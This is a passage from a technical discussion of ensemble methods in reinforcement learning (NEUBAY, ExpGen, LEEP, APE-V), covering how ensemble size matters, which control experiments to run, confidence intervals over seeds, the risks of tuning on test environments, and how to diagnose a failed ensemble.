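On all four benchmarks, going from 20 to 100 models improved scores more than going from 5 to 20. The gains show no sign of levelling off, and the table stops at 100 models, so these results don't support Ni and colleagues' conclusion that 100 is close to the practical limit of what a larger ensemble can offer in these tasks.

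However, the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of a larger ensemble. The smaller ensembles used the learning rate and the share of recorded data that had worked best with 100 models. Their performance might have dropped less if these settings had been tuned for each size.

Ensemble size also affects NEUBAY in two ways. The agent trains in the models, and their disagreement determines when an imagined episode ends. If predictions are normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from five models is typically off by about 35%, compared with 7% for 100 models. With five models, episodes may therefore end in the wrong places even if the models offer enough variety. To separate the two effects, one could train the agent in only five models while still measuring disagreement across all 100.

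ExpGen depends much less on size. Zisselman and colleagues report these test scores on Maze, averaged over ten runs:

| Members | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 8.02 | 8.15 | 8.00 | 8.22 |

This is a gain of two more mazes solved in every hundred, which they describe as an improvement with size, although eight members did slightly worse than six. The number of votes needed for agreement must also have changed, since ExpGen requires six votes with ten members and four members can't cast six. Four members and an exploring policy need 125 million steps, compared with 275 million for ten members and an exploring policy, and keep over 90% of the gain over PPO. A designer short of computing time could use four members on Maze.

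The difference between the two methods makes sense because NEUBAY's policy learns only from its models, so it can't learn to handle a possibility that none of them include. ExpGen uses its ensemble mainly to detect uncertain states, and a few members can be enough for that.

Because ExpGen's members train separately, one can also study the effect of ensemble size without new training, by evaluating subsets of the trained members. Ten members can form 210 groups of four, and averaging results over many groups reduces the effect of one lucky or unlucky member. This doesn't work for LEEP, because removing a member would have changed how the others trained.

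### Controls that separate the explanations

Each control in this table removes one part of an ensemble method. If the full method still does better than the control, the explanation in the middle column is not enough to account for the gain.

| Control | Explanation it tests | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| One larger network at equal cost | Any extra computation would have helped | None for LEEP, APE-V or ExpGen |
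| Best single member | One good network does all the work | APE-V on Walker2d |
| Ensemble without the special training | Combining several networks is enough | LEEP without its penalty |
| Frozen belief | The belief updates don't matter | APE-V on Walker2d |
| Policy without memory | A better fixed policy is enough | NEUBAY |

The missing control in the first row would be easy to run. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights, so a single network twice as wide would be about the size of LEEP's four members together. It should get the same data but its own tuning, since a wider network may need a different learning rate.

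The designer should choose the best member on one set of levels and report its score on another, because the highest score in the first set is partly luck. Suppose ten members would each solve 56% of all possible mazes, and the designer tests each on 100 different ones. By luck alone, the best will appear to solve about 64%. An ensemble that solves 60% would then look worse than its best member, although it is better than all of them.

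Comparing an ensemble only with its own members can also overstate its benefit. The members may be weaker than an ordinary agent because they had less data or had to learn from data the other members collected. The comparison should include both the best member and a separately trained single agent.

The third control matters because averaging helps even when the networks represent nothing about the environment, as with the distilled students in the previous section. The closest equivalent for APE-V is the version that Ghosh and colleagues trained without a belief and reweighted only at test time.

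Freezing APE-V's belief on one member tests two explanations together, since it also gives that member's score. A second version would freeze the weights at their equal starting values, to test whether the agent gains anything from updating them. A third would give the agent the weights from a different episode, because almost any change in the weights might make an agent in front of a locked door try another door. If those weights work as well as the agent's own, the agent benefits from varying its actions and isn't learning from evidence.

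For the memory control, Ni and colleagues retuned the memoryless agent by searching again for the best share of recorded data, which makes its strong results in locomotion more convincing. A control that isn't retuned can lose simply because its settings suit a different method. The opposite control keeps memory but removes the ensemble. PPO with memory did no better than plain PPO on new mazes, so memory alone doesn't explain ExpGen's gain.

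### Seeds and confidence intervals

Two runs of the same algorithm can end with very different scores because of their random seeds. If $n$ runs have mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$, and their scores are roughly normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is

$$\bar x \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where $t_{n-1}$ is a constant that allows for having estimated $s$ from few runs. The margin is about $1.6s$ with four runs, $1.2s$ with five, $1.05s$ with six and $0.7s$ with ten. The main experiments used four runs for APE-V, five for LEEP, six for NEUBAY and ten for ExpGen.

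On Walker2d with medium data, NEUBAY averaged 106.4 over six runs, compared with the previous best of 95.5. Its standard deviation was 23.0, so the 95% confidence interval for its mean runs from about 82 to 131. That interval includes the previous best, so six runs aren't enough to establish that NEUBAY is better there.

An interval for the difference between two methods is a better comparison than two separate intervals, which can overlap even when the difference is clear. If the published margins for APE-V on new mazes are standard deviations, the interval for its lead over a single network is about 1 to 13 percentage points after training on 200 mazes, and −2 to 10 after training on 1,000.

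Zisselman and colleagues use a stratified bootstrap to compute 95% confidence intervals for results across all 16 Procgen games. They draw ten runs with replacement from each game's ten, recalculate the overall score, and repeat this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these scores. Drawing within each game keeps every game equally represented.

If every run trains on the same 200 levels, none of these intervals accounts for variation due to the choice of levels. A method could suit those levels by chance, and running more seeds would not reveal this. Since the agent's uncertainty comes from having seen so few levels, a good test should also repeat the experiment with different sets of 200.

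### Tuning on the test environment

If a designer chooses settings by their test scores, those scores are no longer a fair test. Tuning NEUBAY this way also takes many steps in the true environment. Ni and colleagues evaluate each policy over 20 episodes with six seeds, so testing one setting can take 120,000 steps in tasks with 1,000 steps per episode. They avoid a related error by reporting the final score instead of the highest score reached during training.

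For ExpGen, Zisselman and colleagues set the number of votes needed for agreement separately in each game, and they don't mention using validation levels to choose it. If a designer tries four equally good thresholds, with ten independent runs for each, and reports the highest mean score, that score will on average be too high by about one standard error. On Maze that is less than 0.1 points, which is small compared with ExpGen's 2.7-point lead over PPO. On Chaser, where scores vary much more between runs, it is about 0.5 points, and ExpGen's lead there is also 0.5.

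Ghosh and colleagues tuned LEEP's penalty on Maze and ran the same search for the competing methods, so the comparison on that game is fairly even. The results on Heist, BigFish and Dodgeball are better evidence for LEEP because they did not tune the penalty on those games.

The usual remedy is to divide the levels into three groups, for training, choosing settings and the final test. With 200 levels, one might train on 160 and keep 40 for choosing settings. A level generator can supply extra levels for validation, but the method has then used more than 200 levels, and the methods it is compared with should get the extra levels too. In LEEP, the roughly 73 levels that a member never trains on can't serve as a validation set, because most of them are in some other member's training set and the penalty passes on what that member learned.

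When only offline data is available, Ni and colleagues suggest testing policies in the learned models instead of the real environment. This would remove the leak, but it can't detect a mistake that all the models share. At a minimum, some of the models should be held out of policy training, since a policy may have learned to exploit the ones it was trained on.

### Diagnosing a failed ensemble

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check |
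|---|---|---|
| Low return in training levels | Too few steps per member, or too strong a penalty for disagreement | Train one member alone with the full budget, then the ensemble with no penalty |
| Members agree and are wrong | The same gaps in their data, or the same network design | On held-out levels, compare how often all fail together with the product of their failure rates |
| Disagreement never resolves | Equally good actions, no evidence within reach, or belief updates that are too small | Force each member's choice in turn and compare the returns |
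| Belief collapses at once | Prediction errors too large for the update rule | Divide all rewards by ten and see whether the weights still collapse |
| Loops between states | Two policies that undo each other's moves, or a fixed policy without memory | Record each state and which network chose the action |
| Value estimates far above real returns | Imagined episodes that are too short | Loosen the cut-off and compare the estimates |

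The first check should be the training return, because the other checks are of little use if the members haven't learned the game. Undertrained members may disagree everywhere, which can be mistaken for caution about new levels.

Lasting disagreement is sometimes harmless. If two routes to the exit are equally long, five members may prefer one and five the other, and more evidence won't make them agree. ExpGen would then explore unnecessarily. If forcing either choice leads to the same return, it is better to pick one route and keep to it.

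A belief that settles quickly may also be right. In the two-switch game, for example, one reward is enough to identify the environment. The designer can check this by measuring how well the member with the most weight predicts the rest of the episode. If its errors stay small, the agent has probably settled on a good member. If the members that lost their weight would have predicted later steps better, the update rule shifts weight too quickly and the errors need rescaling.

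Longer runs of exploration can break loops. In ExpGen, lowering the chance of stopping after each exploratory step from 50% to 20% would raise the share of runs that last at least five steps from 6% to 41%. But the agent would also spend more time exploring when one step would have been enough. Zisselman and colleagues tried 20%, 50% and 80%, and 50% worked best.

When value estimates are too high and longer imagined episodes aren't possible, Ni and colleagues recommend a lower discount factor or a lower learning rate for the part of the network that handles memory. A lower discount factor gives distant rewards less weight, so it can also lower the estimated value of exploration.
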